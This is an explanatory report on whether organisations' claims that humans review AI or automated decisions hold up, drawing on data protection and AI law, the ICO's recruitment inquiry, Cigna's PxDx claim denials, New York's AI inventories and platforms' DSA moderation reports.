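# How trustworthy are organisations' self-reports about human oversight of AI decisions?

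## What does it mean to say that a human oversees an AI's decisions?

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors the system's decisions, can judge them, and can change or stop them. Employers, insurers, social media platforms, welfare offices and police forces use AI to sort people or their posts, and many of them say that a staff member, the reviewer, checks the AI's decision before or after it takes effect. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk uses of AI, and *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa among the countries that already enforce similar but less specific rules.

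Outsiders mostly learn about this oversight from self-reports, which are statements an organisation makes about its own conduct. These include privacy notices, letters to regulators, sales brochures and survey answers. The reporting gap is the difference between what the organisation reports and what an independent measurement finds. This gap is harder to measure for oversight than for a factory's emissions, where both figures are in the same units, because it is often unclear what the organisation has claimed.

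### Four claims in one sentence

When a company uses software to score job applicants and tells them that "a manager makes the final decision", it may be claiming any of four things.

| Claim | What the company asserts | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | It has a rule that a manager decides | A written policy, or an "approve" button on the manager's screen |
| Participation | A manager took part in every case | A name and a time recorded against each decision |
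| Judgement | The manager considered each case and had the power to change the result | Signs that the manager read the application, had time to do so and was free to disagree with the score |
| Correction | Managers caught the software's errors | A count of wrong scores, and of how many the managers put right |

Evidence for one claim does not prove the next. A written policy does not prove that staff follow it, and they may skip it when they have a long queue. A manager's name can appear against every rejection even if the manager read none of the applications, because adding it takes only a click. Approving an AI's output without considering whether it is right is called rubber-stamping. A manager who does read every application may still miss errors, because the screen leaves out the fact that would reveal them or because the score has already influenced the manager's judgement.

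*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, describes two public services where staff formally oversaw automated decisions but often did not provide an effective check. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories, which determined how much support each person got. Advisers took part in the procedure and had the authority to override the algorithm, but many had little real power to change the result. They had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients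 had declared. Staff were formally responsible for validating each debt notice, but many passed the notices on without proper review because their targets rewarded volume.

The size of a reporting gap therefore depends on how one reads the claim. Suppose, using invented figures, that the hiring software proposes 10,000 rejections in a year and the company reports that managers review them all. An auditor finds a manager's name on 9,900 of them and finds that managers opened the application in 4,000. The auditor also estimates that 500 of the proposals were wrong, of which managers reversed 50. If the company meant only that a manager took part, its claim was false for 1% of the rejections. If it meant that a manager considered the application, the claim was false for at least 60%. An applicant who took it to mean that managers catch the software's mistakes would be wrong about roughly 90%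 of those mistakes.

### What the law requires

European data protection law restricts decisions in which no person plays a real part. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Irish Data Protection Commission's public guide, *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists three exceptions: the person has expressly consented, the decision is necessary for a contract, or EU or national law authorises it.

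The word "solely" leaves open how much the person has to do. The Article 29 Working Party, which at the time brought together Europe's data protection regulators, said in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) that oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The person who carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, repeats this in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*.

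The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since put a version of that answer into UK law. It replaced article 22 of the UK GDPR with articles 22A to 22D, fully in force since 5 February 2026. Under article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK regulator, explains in *Meaningful human involvement* that a person is meaningfully involved if they can exercise real influence over the decision before it applies, and have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. Someone who passes on the system's result without thinking about whether it is appropriate is not meaningfully involved.

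A recruiter who reviews all the candidates' scores, answers and CVs before deciding would pass the test. A psychologist who helped to design the scoring model would not, because that work was done long before any decision about a particular candidate. The ICO also expects meaningful involvement in the decision about each candidate. A manager who studies the top scorers but approves everyone else's rejection without review has made a human decision only about the top scorers.

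In terms of the four claims, this is a test of judgement, so neither a policy nor a click satisfies it. But the same Act has a far weaker test for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". On a literal reading, an override button that nobody ever presses would satisfy this test. For everyone else, article 22D lets ministers declare, with Parliament's approval, that particular kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement. The ICO's detailed guidance is also unsettled. The ICO published its chapter on scope, *What is ADM?* (2026), as a draft on 31 March 2026, and in November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

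The AI Act comes at oversight from the design of the system. It covers uses that the EU classes as high-risk, among which the European Commission's *AI Act* mentions software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates people's credit. According to the text of the law in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider of such a system has to supply it in a form that enables the people overseeing it to

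- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular situation;
- stop the system.

Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These requirements all concern what overseers are able to do. Although Article 14 states that oversight must aim to prevent or minimise harm, it doesn't specify what share of errors overseers must catch.

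These duties do not apply yet, because legislators postponed them in an amending regulation of 8 July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. One reason for the delay, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), is that the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026. A system already on the market when the duties begin to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An employer that buys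 CV-sorting software in 2027 and does not change it may therefore never have to meet the AI Act's standard of oversight for it.

### Why the claim pays

*Humans in the lead* (2026), LOTI's report for London councils, points out that under data protection law, human review is a task organisations must carry out properly and also determines whether a decision counts as solely automated. An organisation that says "a person decides" is therefore both describing its conduct and choosing which rules apply to it.

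In the UK, an employer whose software rejects applicants on its own must tell them about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The ICO says an employer with meaningful human involvement in each decision is "out of scope" of these provisions, though the rest of data protection law still applies. Human involvement matters more with sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin, because article 22B forbids significant, solely automated decisions using such data unless the person has explicitly consented or a narrow public-interest condition applies.

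For police forces the exchange is even more direct, because a claim of human review can replace the suspect's own chance to object. A force can leave out the safeguards where, for example, they would obstruct an investigation, provided that it reconsiders the decision as soon as it reasonably can, with a person meaningfully involved.

Companies probably have a stronger incentive to overstate their human review in the EU than in Britain, because in the EU a decision can be unlawful if it is found to be solely automated. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the British reform as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A British company that overstates its review of decisions based on ordinary personal data therefore usually avoids some paperwork and complaints rather than a prohibition.

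Regulators recognised early that organisations might be tempted to fake human involvement. The Working Party's 2017 draft, quoted with approval by Privacy International (2017), warned that "the controller cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement" (the controller is the organisation responsible for the data). *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) ties Uber's fine of 825 million euros to Article 22, but a breach can be fined only if somebody checks. The US campaign group EPIC objects that the ICO's guidance covers only an "extremely narrow area", namely consequential decisions with no meaningful human involvement. If that is right, whether the guidance applies depends heavily on whether a human was meaningfully involved, which the organisation is usually the first, and often the only, party to report.

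### What a reviewer needs

The EDPS paper is more useful than the statutes for working out what would make such a report true. It distinguishes "meaningful" oversight, in which a person is actively involved and improves the decisions, from "effective" oversight, which has a tangible good effect on outcomes. That is roughly the difference between judgement and correction. It then takes over four conditions from research by Sterz and colleagues, and treats all four as necessary:

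1. The system gives reviewers a means to intervene and override it.
2. Reviewers have the information they need to understand and evaluate its decisions.
3. Reviewers have agency, meaning that they really are able to override a decision when that is appropriate.
4. Reviewers have fitting intentions: they are trying to make the decisions fair, and not, say, to clear the queue.

The EDPS adds measures that the organisation has to provide, above all enough time per case, training that includes examples of the system failing, and expertise in the subject where the decision calls for it. For example, a person overseeing a system that reads MRI scans must be able to read them too.

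An outsider can fairly easily check whether the screen has an override function and whether a training course exists. Authority is harder to check because it depends on what happens to an employee who disagrees with the system too often, as the Polish advisers learned. Intentions are harder still. The EDPS cites a study by the European Commission's research centre, with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, in which employees tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness even when nobody had spelled those interests out. Such reviewers could meet every other condition and still leave a discriminatory result in place.

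Automation bias is the tendency of people to defer to a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Unlike rubber-stamping, it can affect reviewers who are trying to assess the case. In one experiment that the EDPS describes, radiologists did look at the mammograms, but their accuracy still fell markedly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The EDPS considers a decision effectively automated when the reviewer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, and its paper borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this. An organisation where this happens may sincerely say that its staff consider every case.

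The AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, but it only requires providers to enable overseers to stay aware of it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that focusing on providers does not adequately address the design and context that cause the bias, and that the awareness requirement is hard to enforce. An inspector can check that the manual contains a warning, but not whether a reviewer had it in mind when making a decision.

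Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) set the most demanding standard in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They judge the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which no description of the review process can establish. They also warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which the reviewer is responsible for preventing harm but unable to do so. An organisation that reports this as human oversight misleads the public and leaves its reviewer to take the blame when something goes wrong.

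### What organisations say in surveys

Surveys can show how many organisations claim that a human oversees their AI's decisions, but not how many of those claims are true. The ICO cites a survey by the background-checking company Zinc of 1,000 HR and talent professionals in the UK, in which 37% said that they automated rejections entirely. This is a surprising admission, because the law has specific rules for such decisions. The other 63% do not necessarily have a person review rejections, since some of them may not use AI at all. According to the headline of the trade article that the ICO cites, 73% of recruiters use it. If both percentages refer to the whole sample, and everyone who fully automates rejections does it with AI, only about 36% use AI and keep a person somewhere in the process.

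These answers are also self-reports. A respondent who says that a manager decides may mean that policy assigns the decision to a manager, that a manager clicks to confirm it, or that a manager reads each application carefully, and the percentages do not show which. A recruiter may also not know which answer is correct. Most of the employers the ICO questioned believed that their tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence the ICO saw suggested otherwise.

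## What did regulators and courts find when they checked such claims?

### Hiring managers who review only the top scorers

The ICO reached that view in an inquiry into recruitment software. Its report, *Recruitment rewired*, draws on evidence that employers supplied voluntarily between March 2025 and January 2026.

According to the ICO's *Introduction* to the report, its staff contacted 37 employers that seemed likely to use automated tools. They found them through web searches and customer case studies on the websites of more than ten software providers. They then read privacy notices and careers pages for signs of automated decisions, and chose employers from a range of sectors, suppliers and hiring stages. The ICO held video meetings with 16 employers and corresponded with the other 21. Some employers demonstrated their software, and the ICO also read their privacy notices, risk assessments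 and records of how they used personal data.

Most of the employers thought the rules on solely automated decisions were unlikely to apply to them, but the ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 (43%) were probably making such decisions. The ICO says only that it saw no clear evidence of such decisions at the other 21, which does not establish that a manager considered every candidate there. The ICO also says that employers' tools were making the decisions "in practice", which sounds as if it covers most of the employers, but its count supports this for fewer than half.

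The tools typically score how well each candidate fits the job, based on written applications and skills tests. Employers generally told the ICO that they required managers to review the scores and manually choose who advanced. But the employers could not consistently show what stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of candidates ranked near the bottom.

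In the ICO's case study, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can read everyone's answers. The manager is trained to review all the scores but in practice concentrates on the green candidates, may look at some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that the manager rubber-stamped the rejections of the red candidates, which makes them solely automated decisions.

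As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 people apply and the tool marks 100 green, 300 amber and 600 red. If the manager reads every green application and half of the amber ones, 250 candidates get a human decision and 750 do not. The employer's statement that a manager reviews applications would be false for most of the people it rejects, although true for everyone it hires. An auditor who opened only the files of successful candidates would find a careful review every time.

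This pattern also limits which mistakes a manager can catch. A manager who reads only the green applications may notice a weak candidate the software overrated, but will not notice a strong candidate it marked red. The employer is unlikely to discover later that it turned away a strong candidate, because it never sees how rejected applicants would have done the job.

The ICO describes the exercise as "not an audit or investigation", and the material it lists consists of employers' explanations, demonstrations and documents, not logs of which applications managers opened. It mostly compared an employer's short answer, that a human decides, with the same employer's longer account of how hiring worked. An employer whose managers ignored the careful process described in its documents could therefore have passed. The number of employers among the 37 that were making automated decisions may be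 higher than 16 for this reason, but it could also be lower, because the ICO only judged the 16 "likely" to be doing so.

The ICO's account doesn't suggest that the employers were lying. Many had bought software that its makers presented as decision support. In 2024 the ICO audited developers of such tools, with their consent, and noted that many had not designed or marketed them to make decisions, but that employers could use the scores that way. A supplier's description of its product can't establish whether a person makes the decisions, because an employer can use the same dashboard to inform a real decision about one candidate and then simply accept the score for another.

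All 16 employers agreed to act on the ICO's recommendations. They can either have a manager properly consider each candidate, or accept that the software decides and give candidates the legal safeguards. Because an employer's promise to improve its review is another self-report, the ICO has sensibly asked for information showing the changes.

### Cigna's doctors and the 1.2 seconds

The ICO had no figures for how long managers spent on each candidate. Comparable figures exist for Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, because journalists obtained the company's own records. In March 2023 ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, and The Capitol Forum reported on a Cigna system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". The system compares the code for a test or treatment with the code for the patient's diagnosis. If Cigna's list accepts the combination,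 the software pays the claim. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor Cigna employs to review claims, who signs the denial.

Former employees told ProPublica that Cigna's medical directors signed these denials in batches without opening patients' files. According to internal documents, they denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That adds up to about 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time work for one person. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, which would take about 40 hours at the average speed.

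The average of 1.2 seconds per claim doesn't show how long a doctor spent on any particular claim, and batches make it even less informative. One former Cigna doctor said that it took ten seconds to do 50 claims, or 0.2 seconds each. If doctors handled 299,000 claims at that speed and gave the other 1,000 a proper review of five minutes each, the average would still be 1.2 seconds.

Cigna's doctors spent 100 hours, or 6,000 minutes, on the 300,000 claims, so at most 6,000 claims, or 2%, can have had a full minute of a doctor's time. If a real review takes five minutes, the maximum is 1,200 claims, or 0.4%. The doctors cannot have considered each claim individually, however they divided their time.

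This assumes that Cigna's spreadsheets recorded all the time the doctors spent. Doctors may have spent more time, for example, deciding which diagnoses justify a vitamin D test. Like the psychologist's work on a scoring model in the ICO's example, that would be work on the rule rather than on any patient's claim. More time might not have helped much. Two former Cigna doctors said the claims sent to them for denial lacked basic information such as the patient's gender.

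The finances suggest that the system depended on speed. Former executives told ProPublica that denying a claim in the usual way, through a nurse and then a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay for inexpensive tests. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. Its staff estimated that this would lead to about 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million in medical costs, or roughly $135 per denial, and Cigna added the test. By these figures, reviewing each claim individually would have cost more than denying it saved. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the list, said that reviewing each rejected claim by hand would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

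None of this shows how many of the denials were wrong. A simple matching rule might be right nearly every time, so few patients would be wrongly denied even if the claim that doctors review denials were false. Appeals don't provide an error rate either, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. In one case that was appealed, a doctor's review failed to correct a mistake. Cigna had refused to cover a $350 vitamin D test for a patient who was himself a physician. A second Cigna doctor reviewed his records and upheld the denial, saying they showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. An independent reviewer later overturned it, noting that the test had confirmed a deficiency.

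A committee of the US House of Representatives also tried to find the error rate, asking Cigna how many PxDx denials patients had appealed and how many of those it had reversed. According to a follow-up by ProPublica, the committee's chair noted that customers in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve a treatment in advance, and that about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. Those refusals did not come from PxDx, and patients probably appeal the decisions most likely to be wrong, so the 80% figure can't be used as the error rate for PxDx.

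### Cigna's reply and the lawsuit

Cigna replied on its website that PxDx only matches codes and involves no algorithms or artificial intelligence. It said it uses PxDx for about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after the patient has received them, and that the software automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks. Most of this is compatible with ProPublica's report. If the 300,000 denials were the other 6%, PxDx checked about five million claims in those two months. Whether the software counts as AI matters little for oversight, because an insurer that says doctors review a simple program's denials is making the same kind of claim.

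Cigna's reply contradicts ProPublica on one point. The company said its process "ensures that medical directors review the claims where codes don't match". This statement fits the documents if "review" means that a doctor's name goes on the denial, but a patient would probably take the word to mean that a doctor had looked at the claim.

Customers sued Cigna in July 2023, partly on this point. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because doctors were the ones using PxDx. Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that argument in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He held that the ordinary meaning of the plan's wording rules out Cigna's reading, under which software could decide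 a claim if a doctor merely "pushes the button". Cigna's defence also failed under a California law that lets only licensed health professionals deny care as medically unnecessary. The judge added that doctors who spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly can't even oversee the algorithm.

The ruling matters beyond Cigna because the judge interpreted the promise that a doctor decides as a promise that the doctor will use judgement, which a click alone does not fulfil. The judge relied on the ordinary meaning of the words, without a statutory test like the UK's "meaningful human involvement". An organisation that writes "a person decides" into a contract may therefore be committing to more than it intended, even where no law on automated decisions applies.

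But the ruling did not establish what Cigna's doctors did. When deciding whether to dismiss a case at this early stage, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law. The 1.2-second figure in the ruling is one of those allegations, taken from the ProPublica article. The judge also dismissed part of the case, including every plaintiff's claim for unpaid benefits, because the plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money.

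The judge did look at evidence on one question, and sided with Cigna. A Cigna medical officer stated that the company sends a separate letter whenever it denies a claim through PxDx, and that it had no such letters for three of the six plaintiffs. The plaintiffs suspected that Cigna often hid its use of the system, but they had no evidence to rebut the officer's statement. The judge found that PxDx had not processed these three people's claims, so they could not sue over its use. They may well have been wrong about how Cigna handled their claims, but the case shows how hard it is for an outsider to contest an organisation's account when the organisation holds all the records.

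In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. Cigna also denied the allegations in the paragraph that contains the 1.2-second figure, and gave no other figure in response.

According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August 2026, Cigna has since given the plaintiffs' lawyers nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and its witnesses have begun to testify under oath for both this case and a parallel one in Connecticut. The parties proposed that the two remaining original plaintiffs ask the court by 29 October 2026 to let them represent other customers, and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. The court has scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, more than four and a half years after ProPublica published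 its report.

### Public agencies that do not list their systems

The ICO and the Californian court each knew which system to examine. Auditors of public agencies often don't, because the agencies have not reported which systems they use.

In 2023, New York State Comptroller Tom DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, examined how New York City governs its use of AI, and he followed up on 27 August 2026. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* reports that the city still had no complete inventory of its agencies' AI tools. It relied on agencies to report their own tools and assessed the risks on a "consultative or voluntary basis". Smart Cities Dive adds that the city had only partially implemented each of the three 2023 recommendations, that agencies were not reporting their use of AI clearly to the city's technology office or the public, and that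 they still did not agree on what counts as AI.

The technology office replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That is some progress, but the number can rise because agencies report more fully or because they use more AI, and it does not show how many tools are still unreported. The city was due to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to analyse agencies' tools and evaluate their risks. In the summer, City Hall said only that the office was moving ahead and that the budget provided for six posts.

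In *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, the journalist Zou (2026) compared a similar inventory, New York State's, with contract records, earlier reports and agencies' own publicity. Only 13 of roughly 100 state agencies had listed any AI that directly affects the public, with 19 programs in total. The state's technology office published the list with a warning that it had not been "independently validated". The Department of Motor Vehicles had listed two tools but not the facial recognition it has used since 2010 to detect fraud. The State Police did not appear, although contract records show that they use Dataminr, an AI service that monitors for threats. At least seven county social services departments used chatbots that were not on the list.

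These omissions could have honest explanations. Agencies can ask the state to keep a tool off the public list for privacy or safety reasons, and nobody has disclosed how many did so. The definition is also unclear. An AI policy specialist at the Federation of American Scientists told Zou that agencies could reach different conclusions about software such as tools that rank permit applications or flag cases for investigation. This ambiguity may also explain why California reported that none of its agencies used AI in a high-risk way last year, despite public controversies over several programs.

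Zou's comparison gives only a minimum for the reporting gap, because it can reveal an unreported system only if that system left a trace elsewhere, such as in a contract or a press release. It would miss an unreported tool that an agency built itself and never publicised.

An inventory is also only the first step towards checking human review. The Comptroller's follow-up covered lists, standards and risk assessments, but not whether officials consider individual decisions. Poland's employment offices and Australia's Robodebt scheme provide better evidence on that. A city could publish a complete and accurate list of its AI tools, name an official responsible for each, and still have the same problems as those two schemes.

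### Why these cases do not give a failure rate

These cases can't show that most claims of human review are false, because investigators did not choose them at random. ProPublica wrote about Cigna because documents and former employees pointed to a problem. Zou looked for systems that were already publicly known and checked whether they were missing. The ICO approached employers whose websites suggested that they made automated decisions.

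Suppose 1,000 organisations all say that a person reviews their AI's decisions. A regulator follows up 20 complaints and leaks and finds that 15 of the statements, or 75%, are false. It could easily get this result whether 50 or 500 of the 1,000 statements were false, because complaints and leaks come mostly from organisations where something has gone wrong. The 75% figure describes organisations that attract complaints and is very little evidence about the rest.

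The ICO's figure of 16 out of 37 is the closest of these findings to a rate, because the ICO reported how many employers it examined, not just the ones with problems. But it covers only employers that advertised their use of recruitment software or appeared in a supplier's case study. Employers that don't publicise their use of the same tools may review candidates more or less carefully.

The selection of cases can also hide failures. Journalists could calculate Cigna's review time only because Cigna counted each doctor's denials and sent its medical directors monthly scorecards. An insurer that signed off denials in the same way but kept no such records would have had no figure to leak. Known cases may therefore come disproportionately from organisations that measure their reviewers' work. Careful review rarely makes the news, but the absence of a scandal is not evidence of it, because poor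 review can also go unreported.

The cases are much better evidence of how a claim can fail than of how often claims fail. Within a single process, reviewers can make a real decision about one candidate and merely click to accept the AI's output for another, while the employer honestly believes that it has human oversight. One well-documented example is enough to show that this can happen. To learn how common such failures are, a regulator would have to draw organisations at random from all those that make the claim and check each in the same way, whether or not anyone had complained.

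## Do online platforms' records match what they report about automation?

Large social media platforms are unusual because outsiders can check them all in the same way, without waiting for a complaint or a leak. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to report twice on how they moderate content, which means removing or restricting posts, accounts and adverts that break the law or the platform's own rules.

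### Two reports on the same decisions

Whenever a platform restricts something, it must give the affected user a statement of reasons. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the platform must also send the statement, without personal data, to the public DSA Transparency Database, which opened in September 2023. According to the Commission's *API and Schema*, the platform must report whether software detected the content, whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated, the date of the post and the date the decision took effect. There is no field for the reviewer, and the database does not hold the post itself, so an outsider cannot judge whether the decision was right.

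Platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU must also publish a transparency report every six months. It gives totals, including how many actions the platform took on its own initiative and how many of those were automated.

A platform's records and its summary should describe the same decisions. If the records show that people made nearly all of them and the summary shows that software did, something is wrong, and anyone with a computer can discover this without access to the platform's systems. The difference between the two figures is not a reporting gap, though, because both are self-reports rather than independent measurements.

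The home page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* shows a total of 3.8 billion records over six months, 43% of them for fully automated decisions. That percentage is based only on what 367 platforms reported about their own decisions.

### The first 100 days

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million records submitted between 25 September 2023 and 2 January 2024 by eight platforms: Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. The researchers then compared the records with each platform's latest summary, copying the figures by hand because every company used its own format.

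X had the most inconsistencies. It marked none of its roughly 466,000 records as involving automation. Its summary, which covered 54 days and only partly overlapped with the study period, listed about 2.05 million actions. By X's own percentages, software took part in roughly 1.5 million of them. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined ten days of submissions from all the large platforms and also found no automated detection or decisions in X's records.

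Meta's platforms Facebook and Instagram reported that they had removed 94% and 98% of violating content automatically. Yet they marked none of their records as fully automated and labelled the great majority of decisions "partially automated". Meta explained in its summary that when the AI is confident enough that a post breaks the rules, it "will typically remove the content or demote it". Trujillo and colleagues suggest Meta may have chosen "partially" because its staff check the software's accuracy. They disagree with that choice because no person takes part in the removal itself.

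TikTok, by contrast, reported less automation in its summary than in the database. Automated removals made up 45% of all removals in the summary, which left out adverts, but 95% in the database. LinkedIn's figures were closer, at 99% in the summary and 85% in the database. Pinterest was the most consistent of the eight platforms.

### After the EU standardised the reports

Some of these differences could have come from comparing different months or differently defined totals. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) partly addressed this by requiring platforms to use a common template with fixed half-year periods for their summaries from 1 July 2025. The EU changed the database's categories to match on the same day. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026) presents consistency checks between the summaries and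 the database as one of the benefits.

In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) compared the first standardised summaries with all 630 million records that the same eight platforms submitted for the second half of 2025. Facebook and Instagram still reported extensive automation in their summaries but recorded no fully automated decisions in the database. X still marked nearly all its records as not automated, although according to the same records it had acted on practically every post on the day it appeared.

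The researchers call this combination implausible, and they are probably right, but it doesn't prove that software made the decisions. The database records dates but not times, so X's decisions could have taken hours. X filed about 218,000 records in six months, or roughly 1,200 a day, which a team of moderators could manage. But it is hard to believe that the team almost never dealt with a post from the day before. Either software acted as the posts appeared, or X filled in the dates carelessly. The content labels also look careless, because X marked almost all of this content as "synthetic media", a category meant for things like AI-generated images, and only a few dozen items as text.

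### How far apart the figures are

With hundreds of millions of records, even a trivial difference between two percentages is statistically significant. Trujillo and colleagues therefore measured the size of each difference with Cohen's h, a standard measure of the distance between two shares. For shares p₁ and p₂, written as numbers between 0 and 1 and with angles in radians, it is

$$h = \left|2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}\right|$$

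The result ranges from 0, when the shares are equal, to π (about 3.14), when one is 0% and the other 100%. The formula gives more weight to differences near the ends of the scale. A rise from 1% to 6% gives an h of 0.29, while a rise from 50% to 55% gives 0.10.

TikTok's figures from 2023 are an example. A share of 0.45 gives 2 arcsin √0.45 ≈ 1.47, and a share of 0.95 gives about 2.69. The difference, Cohen's h, is about 1.22. Statisticians usually call an h above 0.8 large.

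In the 2026 study, TikTok's two figures had become fairly similar, but Pinterest, YouTube and LinkedIn now reported far more automation in their summaries than in their records. The table shows how many actions each platform took on its own initiative for breaches of its own rules, according to each report, and whether the reports agreed on the automated share.

| Platform | Actions in database | Actions in summary | Similar automated share? |
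|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million | Yes, if "partially" counts as automated |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million | Yes |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million | Yes |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million | No |
| YouTube, adverts | 49.0 million | 48.3 million | No |
| YouTube, other content | 0.2 million | 30.0 million | No |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million | No |

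X is missing from the table because it reported 20.9 million such actions in its summary and none in the database.

Missing records could explain the differences at LinkedIn and for YouTube's ordinary content. LinkedIn's database entries cover about one in 27 of the actions in its summary, and YouTube's about one in 176. If the platforms mainly left out automated decisions, the database would show a much higher share of human decisions than the full set, even if every label were correct.

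Missing records can't explain the mismatch for YouTube's adverts, because its two totals for restricted adverts differ by only 1.5%. But the h for the automated share is 1.5, which means the two percentages are at least 46 points apart. The two reports therefore disagree by more than 20 million on how many restrictions were automated, and comparing the totals alone would not reveal this.

### Mistakes or misreporting?

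Part of the disagreement probably comes from different interpretations of "automated". Suppose a moderator decides that an image breaks the rules, and software then finds and removes 10,000 copies. One employee could reasonably record 10,000 partially automated decisions, because a person judged the image. Another could report 10,000 automated removals, because nobody looked at the copies. For this reason, Trujillo and colleagues ask the Commission to define solely, partially and non-automated moderation more clearly.

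Something similar might explain Pinterest's figures. Pinterest marked 99% of its records as partially automated decisions on content that software had not detected. People would then have found about 900,000 items a day, which is much easier to believe if one human judgement covered many copies. Pinterest's 2023 summary had separate totals for manual, hybrid and automated moderation, much like the database. The 2026 comparison used the summaries' figures for solely automated actions, so Pinterest could have gone from the most consistent platform to the one with the largest difference by moving its hybrid cases to another category.

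The result also depends on how researchers classify partially automated decisions. The 2026 study counted those in the database as automated, which is why Facebook's two figures look similar. It apparently also required the detection to be automated, since Pinterest would otherwise have come out as almost entirely automated in both reports. This grouping is a problem for assessing human oversight, because "partially automated" covers both a moderator who decides on every post the software flags and one who checks a sample of the software's decisions afterwards.

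Other figures suggest that companies interpret the forms differently. YouTube reported that its software's recall, the share of violations it catches, was 99.96% for adverts and 0.15% for other content. In 2023 Snapchat attributed hundreds of records to "trusted flaggers", organisations that EU countries appoint to report illegal content, before any country had appointed one. Snapchat had an internal programme with the same name, and the researchers regard the misattribution as an honest mistake. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) similarly concludes that platforms' heavy use of catch-all labels may be partly due to poor design of the database's content categories.

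Separate reporting systems are a likely cause of the mismatch at X. The 2026 study rated the quality of each platform's reporting from 1 to 5, and X scored 1 for its database records but 4.67 for its summary, the highest any platform received. The researchers take this gap as a sign that independent teams prepare the two.

Platforms also have no clear reason to hide automation in one public report while announcing it in another. The DSA requires human involvement when users complain about a decision but lets platforms automate the original decision. They therefore have less incentive to overstate human review than an employer who can escape the rules on automated decisions by saying that a manager decides. In TikTok's 2023 mismatch, its records suggested more automation than its summary did.

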